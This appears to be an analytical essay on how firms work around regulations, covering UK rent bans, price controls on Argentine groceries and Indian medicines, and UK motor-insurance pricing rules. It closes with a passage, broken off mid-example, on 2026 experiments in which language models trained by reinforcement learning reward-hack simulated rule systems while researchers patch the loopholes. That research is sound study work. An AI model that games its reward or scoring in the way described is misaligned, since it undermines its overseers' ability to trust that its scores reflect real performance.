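Rent is the broadest item on the list. A landlord who could not demand a large deposit could still ask for six months' rent in advance, which gives much the same protection against a tenant who stops paying, or invite applicants to bid above the advertised rent. The 2019 Act did not prohibit either practice because neither was a new fee.

The Renters' Rights Act 2025 restricted rent in advance and rental bidding from 1 May 2026. Landlords in England may not ask for or accept more than one month's rent in advance, or take any payment before the tenancy agreement is signed, according to Crawley Borough Council's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act 2025*. Reading Borough Council's *Renters Rights Act* says they also may not ask for, encourage or accept an offer above the advertised rent. LandlordZONE's *Official guidance on how 'bidding wars ban' will work published*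 reports that government guidance applies the bidding rule to property websites, emails and WhatsApp messages, so landlords can't avoid it by taking bids in a private chat.

Fraser's *Renters' Rights Act*, a letting agent's guide, says that landlords had used rent in advance "for years" to reduce their risk. The two practices therefore don't prove that landlords moved to the next loophole after 2019. Rent in advance may have become more common once the law capped deposits, but showing this would require figures from before and after the cap.

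The 2025 Act is a better test of whether another restriction leads to another workaround, and people were preparing for it before it took effect. Fraser's guide promised landlords "legal strategies" for keeping their financial security without rent in advance. Landlords could most simply get around the bidding ban by advertising a rent above what they expect and accepting a lower offer, since the rule forbids only offers above the advertised rent. This is less attractive than an auction that starts low, because a landlord who advertises too high a rent risks an empty flat. If landlords do it anyway, advertised rents should rise relative to agreed rents.

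## Price controls on listed groceries and medicines

Some price controls name individual products, down to the number of milligrams in a tablet. If a maker switches to an unlisted product, we can say what changed and often by how much. It is harder to say how much a landlord has changed to avoid a rent cap, because the cap covers a whole category of homes.

### New varieties in Argentine supermarkets

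Argentina has capped the prices of selected supermarket products while leaving similar ones uncontrolled. Aparicio and Cavallo (2021), in *Targeted Price Controls on Supermarket Products*, followed the daily online prices of both groups. The controls had a small effect on inflation, which reversed soon after the government lifted them. Shops kept the controlled goods in stock, although people commonly expect price caps to cause shortages. Firms introduced new varieties at higher prices in the same narrow categories as the controlled goods.

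If the price of plain crackers is capped, for example, their maker might launch a version with seeds, which is nearly the same product but has no cap. Shoppers can still buy the plain crackers, whereas a hotel guest can't decline a compulsory checkout charge. The maker recovers money only from shoppers who switch, so to calculate an offset rate we would need to know how many switched and how much the seeds cost.

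Prices don't always rebound when controls end. *Can VAT Cuts and Anti-Profiteering Measures Dampen the Effects*, a working paper on a later Argentine episode, used barcode data from more than 3,000 supermarkets. The government had temporarily cut the sales tax on food and capped prices to stop shops from profiteering. In the supermarket chains that officials monitored, capped prices stayed below their level before the tax cut. Unmonitored independent shops raised prices more when the tax returned than they had lowered them when it was cut.

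### How India lists its medicines

India's Drug Price Control Order of 2013 caps particular strengths and forms of a medicine, so the distance between a capped product and an uncapped one can be measured more exactly. Dean (2023), in *Who Benefits from Pharmaceutical Price Controls?*, gives the example of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. The 250 mg and 500 mg doses were on the government's list of essential medicines, and the 125 mg dose was not. The order also left out pills that combine two or more ingredients.

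Officials set a ceiling by taking the average price that retailers paid for all brands with at least 1% of the market and adding 16% for the retailer. Each brand counted equally, however much it sold. A ceiling at the average forces down the prices of only the more expensive brands. For medicines off the list, the government monitors prices and lets manufacturers raise them by up to 10% a year, according to *Improving access to medicines by popularising generics*.

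Chinu Srinivasan, who works for a non-profit drug maker, told The BMJ that if the order controlled 500 mg paracetamol, companies could make less of it and more of another dose, "say 650 mg".

### Paracetamol, 150 milligrams away

Indian buyers shifted from price-controlled 500 mg paracetamol tablets towards more expensive, uncontrolled 650 mg tablets. In The Wire Science's *The Uniquely Indian Paracetamol Problem*, Ajay Bhaskarabhatla, an economist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes his group's study of monthly prices and sales in 24 regions from March 2007 to June 2015. Over that period, the 500 mg tablets' share of combined sales of the two strengths fell from around 75% to about 50%, while the price of the 650 mg tablets rose.

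The whole shift can't be attributed to the order, because the starting figure dates from six years before it. Bhaskarabhatla's group compared India with 74 other countries and found the move to 650 mg nowhere else. That makes a worldwide change in medical practice unlikely, but a trend specific to India could have begun before the order and continued after it.

Differences between firms are better evidence. Companies that spent more on marketing cut the 500 mg share of their production further, and raised their 650 mg prices more, as the order approached and in the months after it took effect. The marketing figures covered each company's whole business, so the researchers also measured influence over doctors by the number of prescriptions for the company's antibacterial drugs, and found similar results.

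A patient with a prescription has little say in which product they get, because Indian law requires pharmacists to supply the exact brand the doctor prescribed. A company that persuades a doctor to write "650" moves the patient to the uncapped product, even though the pharmacist still stocks the cheaper tablet.

*How Does Regulation Impact Strategic Repositioning by Firms Across Submarkets?*, a journal article on the same order, predicts that firms will shift demand to "proximate, unregulated submarkets", and more so if they are good at shifting demand. The first prediction is very nearly Yudkowsky's claim. The second offers a reason, missing from his account, why some firms move and others with the same options do not.

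### Metformin and the ceiling itself

Metformin, a diabetes drug, may be a second case of this. The order capped the price of the 500 mg tablet, which made up 63% of metformin sales, but not the prices of other strengths and combinations. ISBInsight, a publication of the Indian School of Business, reports that the three leading combinations of metformin with another diabetes drug outsold metformin itself, with 59.5% of sales between them. It attributes this to the controls but gives no earlier figure, so the combinations may have been just as popular before.

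The main finding of the study behind that report, *Mitigating regulatory impact* (Bhaskarabhatla, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017), was instead that firms together raised the price of the 500 mg tablet before the order took effect. Officials based the ceiling on market prices, so the increase raised the ceiling.

Under this formula, firms gain more by raising prices together than alone. If ten brands count towards the average, one that raises its price by 10 rupees lifts the average by only 1 rupee and loses customers to the other nine. If all ten raise their prices by 1 rupee, the average rises by the same amount and none loses customers to the others. According to ISBInsight, 16 of the 112 firms selling metformin had a large enough market share to count towards the average, and these 16 coordinated more strongly than the rest. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues offer anecdotal evidence that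 trade associations helped firms coordinate.

Of all the moves in the Indian studies, this one is closest to what the firms were already doing. The tablet stays the same and the patient's bill barely changes, because the firms have changed the limit instead of the product. Like Bread's early rate rises, the move depends on someone knowing that a rule is coming.

The scheme may also have been unusual. Gupta and Cao (2025), in *Price Controls with Imperfect Competition and Choice Frictions*, looked for the same behaviour across the whole list. For each month of data, they calculated the ceilings that officials would have set using that month's prices, and found no rise before the order. They argue that firms expected more price control but not a formula based on average prices. The two results can both be right, since an average over hundreds of medicines could easily hide a successful scheme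 in one.

### Little displacement across the whole list

Gupta and Cao's study is the strongest evidence against general displacement in India. Using monthly sales data from 2010 to 2019 for nearly every medicine sold in private pharmacies, they compared listed medicines with unlisted ones that treat different conditions. Brands that had been above the ceiling fell in price by 24% and sold 36% more. Manufacturers cut the prices of brands already below the ceiling by about 5%, presumably to compete.

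Total sales of listed medicines rose by 6%, and sales of unlisted medicines in the same therapeutic class fell by half, the opposite of what would be expected if firms had been moving patients to unlisted products. Gupta and Cao treat each strength of a molecule as a separate medicine, so the group whose sales fell includes unlisted strengths of listed molecules. They also found no significant change in the number of new brands that firms launched, in contrast to the new varieties in Argentina.

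Their figures suggest why many firms had little lost profit to make up. A 24% price cut with 36% more sales leaves revenue about 3% higher. In the five groups of medicines that Gupta and Cao modelled, most firms had been charging between two and ten times what a tablet cost them to make. With those changes in price and sales, a brand priced at twice its cost would lose roughly 29% of its profit, but a brand priced at ten times its cost would lose less than 1%. Firms recovered income through extra sales of the capped product, whereas elsewhere they do so through a fee or a new variety. They would still have earned more from a patient who moved to an uncapped product, so they still had a reason to encourage the switch.

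Sales of statins, which lower cholesterol, fit this pattern. In *Does price regulation affect atorvastatin sales in India?*, Selvaraj, Farooqui and Mehta (2019) tracked the listed 5 mg and 10 mg strengths of atorvastatin, a statin. After the government announced the price ceilings, the trend in these strengths' share of the statin market rose by 0.12 percentage points a month, or about 1.4 points a year.

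Jaikumar, Chintagunta and Sahay (2024) disagree about sales. In *Do No Harm?*, they used sales in the Philippines to estimate what would have happened in India without the order, and concluded that sales of regulated medicines fell. They attribute the fall to firms no longer promoting medicines that had stopped earning much. According to the American Marketing Association's *How an Indian Government Policy Backfired* (2024), firms promoted related, unregulated medicines instead. The change was greatest in prescriptions from doctors with less formal training. A firm making this switch might replace atorvastatin in its promotions with rosuvastatin, a different molecule that also lowers cholesterol.

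Gupta and Cao confirm part of this, finding that spending on visits to doctors fell by 16% for brands above the ceiling. But the average firm had spent only about $6,500 a year promoting each of these medicines, so the cut came to about $1,000, which seems too small to have affected the market much. *Effects of pharmaceutical price regulation*, an earlier paper by Jaikumar and colleagues, also covers a shorter period, with only 12 months of data after the order compared with about six years for Gupta and Cao. Patients may have taken a while to respond to lower prices.

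The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance (2020), an industry body, says that listed strengths sold no faster than others after the order. Its members prefer fewer controls, so they benefit from a finding that controls don't help patients. Dean found that sales fell where the controls were strictest, but she excluded unlisted products in controlled classes from her comparison because the order might have affected them too. Excluding them makes her price estimates more reliable, but it also means her comparison can't show whether patients switched to those products.

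Nobody has found much sign that sellers respond to the controls by lowering quality either. More than 75% of the doctors in Gupta and Cao's survey said their view of product quality hadn't changed. Gupta and Cao add that makers of the more expensive brands often export to countries with strict standards and would risk that business by lowering quality. Doctors can't check a tablet's contents by looking at it, though, so they could have missed a small decline.

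### Nearest or most profitable?

We don't have prices for individual patients, so we can't measure in dollars how far each substitute was from the capped product, as we could for the hotel. But the differences between products are clear enough to rank.

| Capped product | Substitute | What changes for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin 500 mg | The same tablet, with a higher ceiling | A little on the price |
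| Supermarket product | New variety in the same narrow category | A higher price and a small change in the product |
| Paracetamol 500 mg | Paracetamol 650 mg | A higher price and 30% more of the drug |
| Metformin 500 mg | Metformin combined with a second diabetes drug | A second active ingredient |
| Listed medicine | Related medicine off the list | A different molecule |

Milligrams of metformin alone would be a poor measure of distance. A combination pill containing exactly 500 mg would be at a distance of zero, even though it also gives the patient another drug.

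For paracetamol, 650 mg was probably the nearest strength to the capped 500 mg dose that companies could use. It is 150 mg away, while the regular US tablet, at 325 mg, is 175 mg away. The 650 mg tablet was also more profitable than the capped one, so both readings of "nearest" predict the same choice. Differences between companies help a little to separate the two readings. The gap between 500 and 650 mg is the same for every company, yet those with the most influence over doctors shifted most. Similarity may explain why companies chose 650 mg, but whether they switched seems to have depended on what each could earn.

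The metformin case would distinguish between the readings if better figures existed. Another strength of plain metformin is a closer substitute for the capped tablet than a combination is. If the order did push firms into combinations, they skipped the closer substitute, possibly because the order exempted all combinations. If officials added one more strength to the list, the cap would cover a firm that had moved to that strength but not firms that had moved to combinations.

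ISBInsight mentions a parallel from Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, where firms switched from price-controlled white rice to flavoured rice, and from controlled milk to cheese. Flavoured rice is a near substitute by any measure. Cheese is close to milk for a dairy, which makes both from the same raw material, but not for a parent who needs milk for a small child. The switch to cheese therefore fits the nearest unblocked strategy model only if distance is measured by the producer's inputs rather than the buyer's needs.

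### When the list grew

India extended its controls several times. In July 2014 the government capped another 108 formulations of diabetes and heart medicines that were not on the essential list, which, according to Dean, surprised the industry. Companies at first refused to comply and went to court. The 108 new ceilings stayed in place, but the companies won a ruling that future ceilings could apply only to medicines on the list, which limited the government's power to add more patches.

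The list of controlled medicines grew from 550 to 870 in late 2015, by Gupta and Cao's count. This expansion was a good opportunity to test whether firms move again when a rule reaches their substitute, but neither the paracetamol data nor Gupta and Cao's main estimates can show whether they did. The paracetamol data stop in June 2015, before the expansion. The main estimates show that displacement was rare on average, but they combine the medicines capped in 2013 with those added in 2015, so they don't isolate what a firm did after losing a substitute it had already moved to.

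GlaxoSmithKline tried a neighbouring product and failed. It asked for an exemption from the price controls for Crocin Advanced, a paracetamol, on the grounds that its extended-release form was innovative. Officials refused. The company, which had withdrawn the product while it waited, then agreed to halve the price and bring it back, according to Citeline's *GSK's Paracetamol ER Expected Back In India In Two Weeks*. An extended-release tablet is arguably closer to an ordinary one than the 650 mg tablet, which contains 30% more of the drug. If so, the 650 mg tablet was the nearest unblocked substitute only because officials had blocked a nearer one.

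In October 2022 the government added 34 medicines to the controls and removed 24. The removals may be as useful to researchers as the additions, because they could show whether a company that switched to another strength because of a price ceiling returns to the original or keeps the substitute, as Synchrony and Bread did.

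## Two bans in UK motor insurance

UK motor insurers set their prices with statistical models, which they refit as new claims come in. In December 2012, a court ruling removed the driver's gender from those models. In January 2022, a regulator banned the practice of charging existing customers more than equivalent new customers for the same policy. Insurers had substitutes available both times, but after the gender ban, a routine refit could make a model rely on a substitute without anyone looking for one.

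### Dropping gender

EU law required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let member states keep an exemption. On 1 March 2011, the European Court of Justice found in the Test-Achats case that the exemption worked against equal treatment, according to *End to gender discrimination*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. Insurers had to stop using gender to set prices from 21 December 2012, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

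Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's cover costs an insurer £400 for a woman and £500 for a man, whatever their job. Half of its customers are roofers, of whom 90% are men, and the other half are dental nurses, of whom 10% are men. As long as the insurer's pricing model includes gender, it gives occupation no weight, because occupation adds nothing to the prediction of cost.

An analyst now deletes the gender column and refits the model to the same claims. Roofers cost £490 on average and dental nurses £410, so a roofer's premium under the new model is £80 higher. The analyst hasn't looked for a substitute, and may not know how many roofers are men. Occupation has become a proxy variable, a permitted piece of data that carries information about a forbidden one.

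| Customer | Price with gender in the model | Price after the refit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male roofer | £500 | £490 | −£10 |
| Female roofer | £400 | £490 | +£90 |
| Male dental nurse | £500 | £410 | −£90 |
| Female dental nurse | £400 | £410 | +£10 |

Bills change by only £10 for nine customers in ten. Men now pay £482 on average and women £418, so £64 of the original £100 gap remains after the ban. The women roofers do worst, since they pay £90 more for the same risk.

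ABI (2010), a research paper from the insurers' trade association, predicted before the ruling that a ban would make the lower-risk gender subsidise the higher-risk one. That happens here, but the proxy makes the subsidy much smaller. The average woman pays £18 more than before, but would pay £50 more if the insurer didn't know its customers' jobs.

### How far the weights move

The same thing happens with any number of variables. Let g be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and let x₁ to xₖ be the permitted variables. The model with gender is

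cost = α + γg + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + error,

where γ is the extra cost of insuring a man. The permitted variables also predict gender to some extent:

g = δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + … + δₖxₖ + remainder.

Substituting the second equation into the first shows what happens when the analyst drops g. The coefficient on each permitted variable xⱼ changes from βⱼ to

βⱼ + γδⱼ.

The shift, γδⱼ, is the extra cost of a man multiplied by how strongly xⱼ predicts being a man, given the other permitted variables. For the roofers it is £100 × (0.9 − 0.1), or £80. The shift is zero only if men and women cost the same or if xⱼ adds no information about gender. The formula is exact for a linear model fitted by least squares to the same data, but only approximate for models that multiply their factors together, which insurers often use.

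The better the permitted variables together predict gender, the more of the gap between men and women remains. If these variables have no effect of their own on risk, the remaining share equals R², the share of the variation in gender that they explain. In the example, R² is 0.8², or 64%. If it were 5%, only £5 of the £100 gap would remain, so the existence of proxies doesn't by itself mean that a ban has failed.

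Suppose officials then ban occupation as well, and the insurer also knows the size of each car's engine. Half of its customers have large engines, and men make up 70% of that group and 30% of the other. The next refit creates a £40 price gap between the two groups, which preserves £16 of the gap between men and women. As in Yudkowsky's story about the drugs, another patch has led to another workaround, but the second proxy is much weaker than the first. An insurer with hundreds of variables would keep more of the gap after each ban, because variables that predict gender poorly on their own can predict it quite well together. For this reason, Prince and Schwarcz (2023) expect proxy discrimination to become a more fundamental problem as AI systems improve and companies collect more data.

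The refit is also an unusual case in which the two readings of "nearest" must agree. Least squares scores a price list by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between what customers pay and what they cost. If the old list was the best fit with gender included, then for any list of the same form that leaves gender out,

error of the new list = error of the old list + mean squared change in customers' bills.

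The old list's error is constant, so the permitted list with the best score is the one that changes customers' bills least. In the example, the mean squared change is 900 for the refitted prices and 2,500 for a flat price of £450. The fitting method also determines how distance is measured, whereas somebody had to choose a measure for the hotel.

### Keeping the risk and removing the proxy

Banning every variable correlated with gender would also discard information about risk. Suppose roofers cost £30 more to insure than dental nurses of the same gender because they drive farther to work. An insurer whose model omits gender would charge roofers £110 more, £30 for the extra driving and £80 because a larger share of them are men.

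Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that keeps the £30 and removes the £80. The insurer first fits the model with gender included, so the gender coefficient is £100 and the occupation coefficient stays at £30. It then calculates prices with gender set to the average, 0.5, for every customer. A roofer pays 400 + 30 + 50, or £480, and a dental nurse pays £450. Two customers who differ only in gender pay the same, and occupation affects the price only through its own effect on risk.

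City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study of a motor insurer's customers in which standard models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than if ethnicity had no effect on prices, even though the models did not use ethnicity. Ethnicity affects these prices partly through postcodes. The study's proposed remedy, like Pope and Sydnor's, is to predict risk from every characteristic, including the protected ones, and then average the protected ones out.

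Both methods require the insurer to record the trait it may not use in pricing. A strict reading of "do not use gender" might therefore rule out the remedy while allowing the proxy. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring companies to collect and disclose data on their customers' membership of protected groups, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. Another of their options is to prohibit any type of discrimination that regulators have not approved. In this case a list of approved factors wouldn't help much on its own. If occupation were on it, the refit would still add £80 to the roofers' premiums.

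An insurer also has little reason to adopt the method alone. Suppose it charges dental nurses £450, while a rival with an ordinary refitted model charges them £410, their average cost. The nurses go to the rival. The first insurer keeps the roofers, who pay £480 and cost £520, and loses £40 on each. Even an insurer that dislikes the proxy effect may therefore be unable to afford to remove it unless a rule binds its competitors too.

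### What happened to premiums by occupation

After the ban, the AA's index of British premiums suggested that insurers were putting more weight on factors other than gender, including occupation, according to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. The formula predicts a shift in this direction. The same article reports the opposing view of Fitch, a credit rating agency, that occupation is a valid rating factor because it gives insurers insight into people's driving habits and lifestyle. Fitch pointed out that insurers had long used occupation, and cited a 2011 survey by the comparison website Confused.com suggesting they had not used it as a proxy for gender.

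Even if Fitch is right that βⱼ is not zero, the weight on occupation could still have shifted, because the ban adds γδⱼ to whatever βⱼ was. The 2011 survey can't show whether it did, because insurers could still put gender directly into their models that year and didn't need a proxy.

Some of the shift may also have been deliberate. In Actuarial Post's *'Unfair' insurance Christmas present from EU*, Simon Douglas, director of AA Insurance, said the ban had led insurers to reassess how they accounted for age, occupation, postcode and the model of car. "Reassess" could describe an analyst refitting a model, or managers meeting to look for something that would separate men from women. According to the article, the youngest women would face the largest increases, often up to 30%, so proxies evidently weren't going to restore their old prices. Other changes in the market were masking the most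 extreme effects, and premiums were falling generally.

Differences between men's and women's quotes have persisted. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone says that customers with the title "Mr" often get higher quotes, and attributes this to differences in factors such as occupation, mileage, claims and convictions. These factors can affect a quote directly, as when an insurer charges a man more because he has two speeding convictions, or by acting as proxies for sex. Average quotes for each title can't separate the two effects.

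A stronger test would collect quotes from the same insurers before and after the ban, changing only an imaginary driver's occupation and keeping age, car, address and record fixed. If quotes for mostly male occupations rose relative to the others, and rose more for young drivers, whose claims differ most by sex, a proxy effect would be the likely explanation. Quotes alone couldn't show whether anyone intended it.

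The law also addresses proxies. Pinsent Masons warned insurers in advance that giving more weight to occupation could amount to indirect discrimination. If builders pay more because they crash more often, for example, men bear most of the extra cost because most builders are men. The firm added that using a direct stand-in for gender, such as shoe size, would also be unlawful. This protection goes further than Pope and Sydnor's method in one respect. Under their method, men in the example would still pay £24 more than women on average, because more men are roofers and roofers cost more to insure.

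### The renewal-price rule

The second ban was on "price walking", in which an insurer offers a low price to win a customer and raises it at each renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat their customers, reported that for a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid an average of £285, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370. Insurers used complex models to identify the people least likely to switch. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), which set out the final rules, estimated that six million home and motor policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk.

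Since 1 January 2022, insurers have been barred from offering a renewal price above their "equivalent new business price", which is what they would charge an otherwise identical new customer. The rule does not limit the new business price itself.

The FCA tried to block the neighbouring practices at the same time. Its *General Insurance Pricing*, which described the proposed remedies, had warned that insurers might sell more extras, or charge more for them, to recoup the lost income. The final rules therefore apply to extras, such as breakdown cover, sold with a home or motor policy. If new customers get an extra free, renewing customers must too. When an insurer works out the equivalent price, it has to count any cash incentives new customers receive and any discounts they negotiate. It should not try to sell people "superficially different products or services at renewal" to charge them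 more.

The rules also cover proxies. If an insurer removed the length of a customer's stay from its model and refitted it, the model might put more weight on a factor such as age, because older people tend to stay longer. Each existing customer would then pay the same as a new customer of the same age, but loyal customers as a group would still pay a higher margin. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules* (2024) explains that insurers must avoid indirect or inadvertent discrimination as well as direct or intentional discrimination, including through factors that correlate strongly with how long people have been customers.

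Yudkowsky's prediction about people assumes that they expect no penalty for ignoring the spirit of a law. The FCA also tried to change that expectation. *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers had to attest that they were complying with "both the spirit and letter of the requirements". The first attestations were due by 31 March 2022, according to *General insurance pricing practices*, an FCA page on later amendments to the rules.

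### How a new product escapes

The rule has a loophole because it only compares prices for the same product. In another example with invented figures, an insurer sells one policy, called Standard. It has 1,000 existing customers who will renew at £500 without looking elsewhere, and it could attract 1,000 new ones at £400 but none at £500. Each customer costs the insurer £350.

| Pricing | Profit from existing customers | Profit from new customers | Total |
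|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule: Standard at £500 for renewals, £400 for newcomers | £150,000 | £50,000 | £200,000 |
| Standard at £400 for everyone | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Standard at £500 for everyone | £150,000 | £0 | £150,000 |
| Standard at £500 for everyone, and a new policy at £400 | £150,000 | £50,000 | £200,000, less the cost of the launch |

The escape works like this:

1. The insurer keeps Standard at £500, because its existing customers will pay that.
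2. The rule then obliges it to quote £500 to newcomers who ask for Standard, and they buy from someone else.
3. It launches a policy called Essential, with slightly different cover, at £400. Nobody holds Essential yet, so the low price doesn't oblige it to cut anyone's renewal.
4. Existing customers stay on Standard unless they look around. Their renewal price matches the price of Standard for a new customer, although new customers no longer buy it.
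5. A year later Essential has 1,000 customers of its own. The insurer can raise its price to £500 for everybody and launch another policy at £400.

The insurer can make at most £150,000 with one product, so the rule costs it £50,000. Essential recovers all of that except the cost of the launch. If the launch costs £20,000, the offset rate is 60%. Measured by the change in customers' bills, Essential is a very close substitute for price walking, since old and new customers pay exactly what they did before and only the newcomers' cover differs. It is also the most profitable option if the launch costs less than £50,000.

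The insurer leaves existing customers on their old policy and sells the superficially different one to new customers, so the FCA's warning about such products at renewal doesn't quite fit. The ban on systematic discrimination is broader and might apply, depending on why the insurer launched the new policy. Argentine food makers did something similar with new varieties of price-capped groceries, but the insurer can do this every year with much the same product.

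### What insurers did

Coen and colleagues tested for these responses in a random sample of 8 million enquiries made between January 2019 and December 2023 to Compare the Market, the largest comparison website for UK motor insurance. The data included each customer's details, every quote they received and, if they clicked through to buy, the quote they chose. The median customer received 64 quotes from 26 insurers.

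The first response was a cut in introductory discounts for people who were unlikely to shop around again. Coen and colleagues model this discount. With δ for the weight an insurer puts on next year's money, λ for the share of customers who will stay without looking, and K for the most it can charge them at renewal, an unregulated insurer takes

δλK / (2 − λ)

off its price for newcomers. If half of customers stay put and δ is 0.9, the discount is 30% of K. The insurer expects to earn it back at renewal, so once the two prices must match, it has no reason to offer it.

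Coen and colleagues identified buyers likely to stay with their insurer by looking at who didn't search again a year later. These buyers were more often young, owners of cheap cars, or out of work through sickness or disability. In 2019, a customer whose predicted chance of not searching again was 10 percentage points higher got a best quote about 6% lower, relative to the 2022 pattern. That discount shrank in 2020, had gone by 2021 and didn't return. Insurers thus reacted before the rule began, as Bread did before the late-fee limit. They had plenty of notice, because the FCA had suggested a ban in 2019. The FCA expected cheap introductory deals to disappear, so this response isn't evasion, although it raised prices for some of the people the rule was meant to protect.

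Pricing of established products changed as soon as the rule took effect. A product with many existing customers of a given type became much less likely to be the cheapest quote for a new customer of that type. Popular products had tended to stay popular from one year to the next, but after the rule they tended to become less popular, because a product that had just gained customers became more expensive.

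The third of insurers with the most existing customers also expanded their range by about 50%, from roughly four products to six, while the others barely changed theirs. The large insurers had shown no such trend before the rule. This is good evidence that the rule contributed, because if customers had simply wanted more choice, smaller insurers would probably have added products too. Any advantage large insurers have in launching products wouldn't explain why they expanded only after the rule.

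Coen and colleagues estimate that the median customer who kept the same product for a second year would pay 40% more than the cheapest quote available. The figure comes from people who bought a policy and searched again a year later, when the original product was still on offer to them. These people are more active than the typical customer, so Coen and colleagues expect the true penalty to be larger. Part of the 40% gap reflects people who had originally chosen a more expensive policy, perhaps for better cover. After subtracting the gap that existed at purchase, the median is still above 20%.

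Coen and colleagues calculated the 40% only for the period after the rule, so it doesn't measure how much the rule achieved. The website's data can't provide a comparable figure for the period before, because until 2022 an insurer could show a searching customer a lower price than the one in the renewal letter. Some penalty would also exist without price walking. People mostly buy whichever policy is cheapest that day, and it is often cheapest because the insurer has priced their risk unusually low. A year later, a different insurer is likely to be cheapest.

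Comparing insurers gives stronger evidence. The penalty was larger for customers whose insurer had added a product to their menu during the year. The difference came from the gap between existing customers' policies and the insurer's own cheapest policy, which was about as competitive as other insurers' cheapest policies. The Standard and Essential example would produce this pattern. Insurers that launch products may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the launches caused the larger penalty.

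### The regulator's evaluation

The FCA's own economists reached a much more favourable conclusion. With data on renewals as well as new policies, Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* that price walking had, at a minimum, fallen significantly.

| Average motor premium | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
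| New customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | Up 24% |
| Existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | Up 5% |

Existing motor customers are less risky on average, so they ought to pay less than new ones. Before the rule they paid only about £21 less, and after it they paid £109 less. These averages don't isolate the effect of the rule, because repair costs and the mix of customers changed too. Chan and colleagues therefore compared groups of policies with and without previous price walking, and estimated that the rule reduced motor premiums by £6.63 on average, or about 1.5%. Over ten years this would save drivers about £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. For home insurance, which the rule also covers, the evaluation found no significant effect on prices.

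Chan and colleagues report no evidence of deliberate attempts to avoid the rules. The breaches supervisors found were mostly technical pricing errors, with a few misunderstandings. When margins still rose the longer a customer stayed, insurers could usually give an acceptable reason. For example, people who choose a more expensive policy for its brand or service are also less likely to shop around later, so they make up a larger share of long-standing customers.

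The evaluation acknowledges that the rule leaves an opening for new products. It cites data from another comparison site, Go.Compare, showing that the number of "essentials" car policies, which are cheaper and cover less, almost tripled after the rule began. Household costs were rising at the time, which may have increased demand for basic cover. But Chan and colleagues describe two ways an insurer might use new products or brands to avoid the rule. With "tiered pricing", it sells a cheap new Bronze version to new customers and relabels the existing policy Silver or Gold. With "brand cycling", it runs several brands, prices one low until it has many customers, then raises that brand's price for everyone and uses another brand to compete for new customers. They say supervisors have to judge each case in context.

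The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chan and colleagues compare the prices that existing and new customers pay, while Coen and colleagues compare a customer's renewal price with the cheapest quote on the market. An existing customer can be better off than before the rule and still pay far more than the cheapest quote. The FCA never intended to eliminate that gap, because it wanted differences between products to give people a reason to search.

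The evaluation is better evidence on whether the rule reduced prices, and *Regulating Inaction*, a working paper, is better evidence on how insurers adapted. Chan and colleagues' sample may miss some adaptation, because a quarter of the insurers in it offered no essentials policies up to 2024. They found no sign that insurers had removed features from their main policies, although the compulsory excess, the part of a claim that the driver must pay, rose in motor insurance. Together, the studies suggest that insurers recovered some of what the rule cost them and that drivers still gained a little on average. Neither study gives an offset rate, which would require data on the insurers' profits from each product.

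### Refitting a model and launching a product

Refitting a pricing model without gender can shift weight to occupation, which is already in the data. The same procedure that set the old prices then finds the closest permitted ones. We don't know how much of the shift after 2012 happened this way, because insurers were also deliberately reassessing their rating factors, but it could have happened without anyone intending it.

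Software could also have produced part of the response in 2022. If programmers add the renewal rule to a model that sets prices for profit, the model will raise the price of a product with many existing customers, because any discount for newcomers must now go to those customers too. But the model can only choose prices for products that exist. It can't set a price for Essential until someone writes the policy terms, names the product and arranges for comparison sites to list it. Coen and colleagues' equations have the same limit. Each insurer in them sells one product, and Coen and colleagues make the argument about launching more in words alongside the mathematics.

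A manager can therefore honestly attest that nobody at the company priced by gender, even though the refitted model charges men £64 more because of their gender. To detect this, a regulator has to refit the model with gender included and see which coefficients change. A product launch leaves different evidence, because the FCA expects insurers to keep records such as the minutes of their pricing committees. The FCA can look up why a company wanted a second policy so similar to the first, and ask the people who approved it.

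## Language models trained while their exploits are closed

Unlike an insurer's pricing model, a language model can write a new plan for getting around a rule, because its output is text. In 2026 several research groups trained language models to earn a reward, closed the exploits the models found, and recorded what happened. These experiments come closer to Yudkowsky's loop of patches than any price rule does, because the optimiser is learned and the researchers control every patch.

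All the groups used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, a scorer gives each a number, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises because the model has found a flaw in the scoring rather than because its answers have improved.

### A loop that writes its own patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For each of 32, they took a real regulation with a known loophole, such as the American rules on when company insiders may sell shares, and removed the amendments that later closed it. They invented the other 40, half of which have a planted loophole in a realistic institution, while the other half move the same rules into made-up worlds.

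Qwen3-30B, the model trained most, reads the rules, the scoring table and any patches so far, then writes a plan in prose. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates society. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list that Qwen never sees, works out the consequences, adds up the points and writes the patches.

Qwen isn't told to look for loopholes. It often refused when Liu and colleagues explicitly asked it to hack the rules, but it almost never refused when they asked only for a high score.

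In each round Qwen writes six plans. A plan that breaks a patch gets a reward of zero, however many points it would have earned. Any other plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 for its rank among the round's valid plans. The training procedure subtracts the average reward of the six, then makes the plans above the average more likely and the others less likely. With invented scores, and a previous best of 100 points, a round might look like this:

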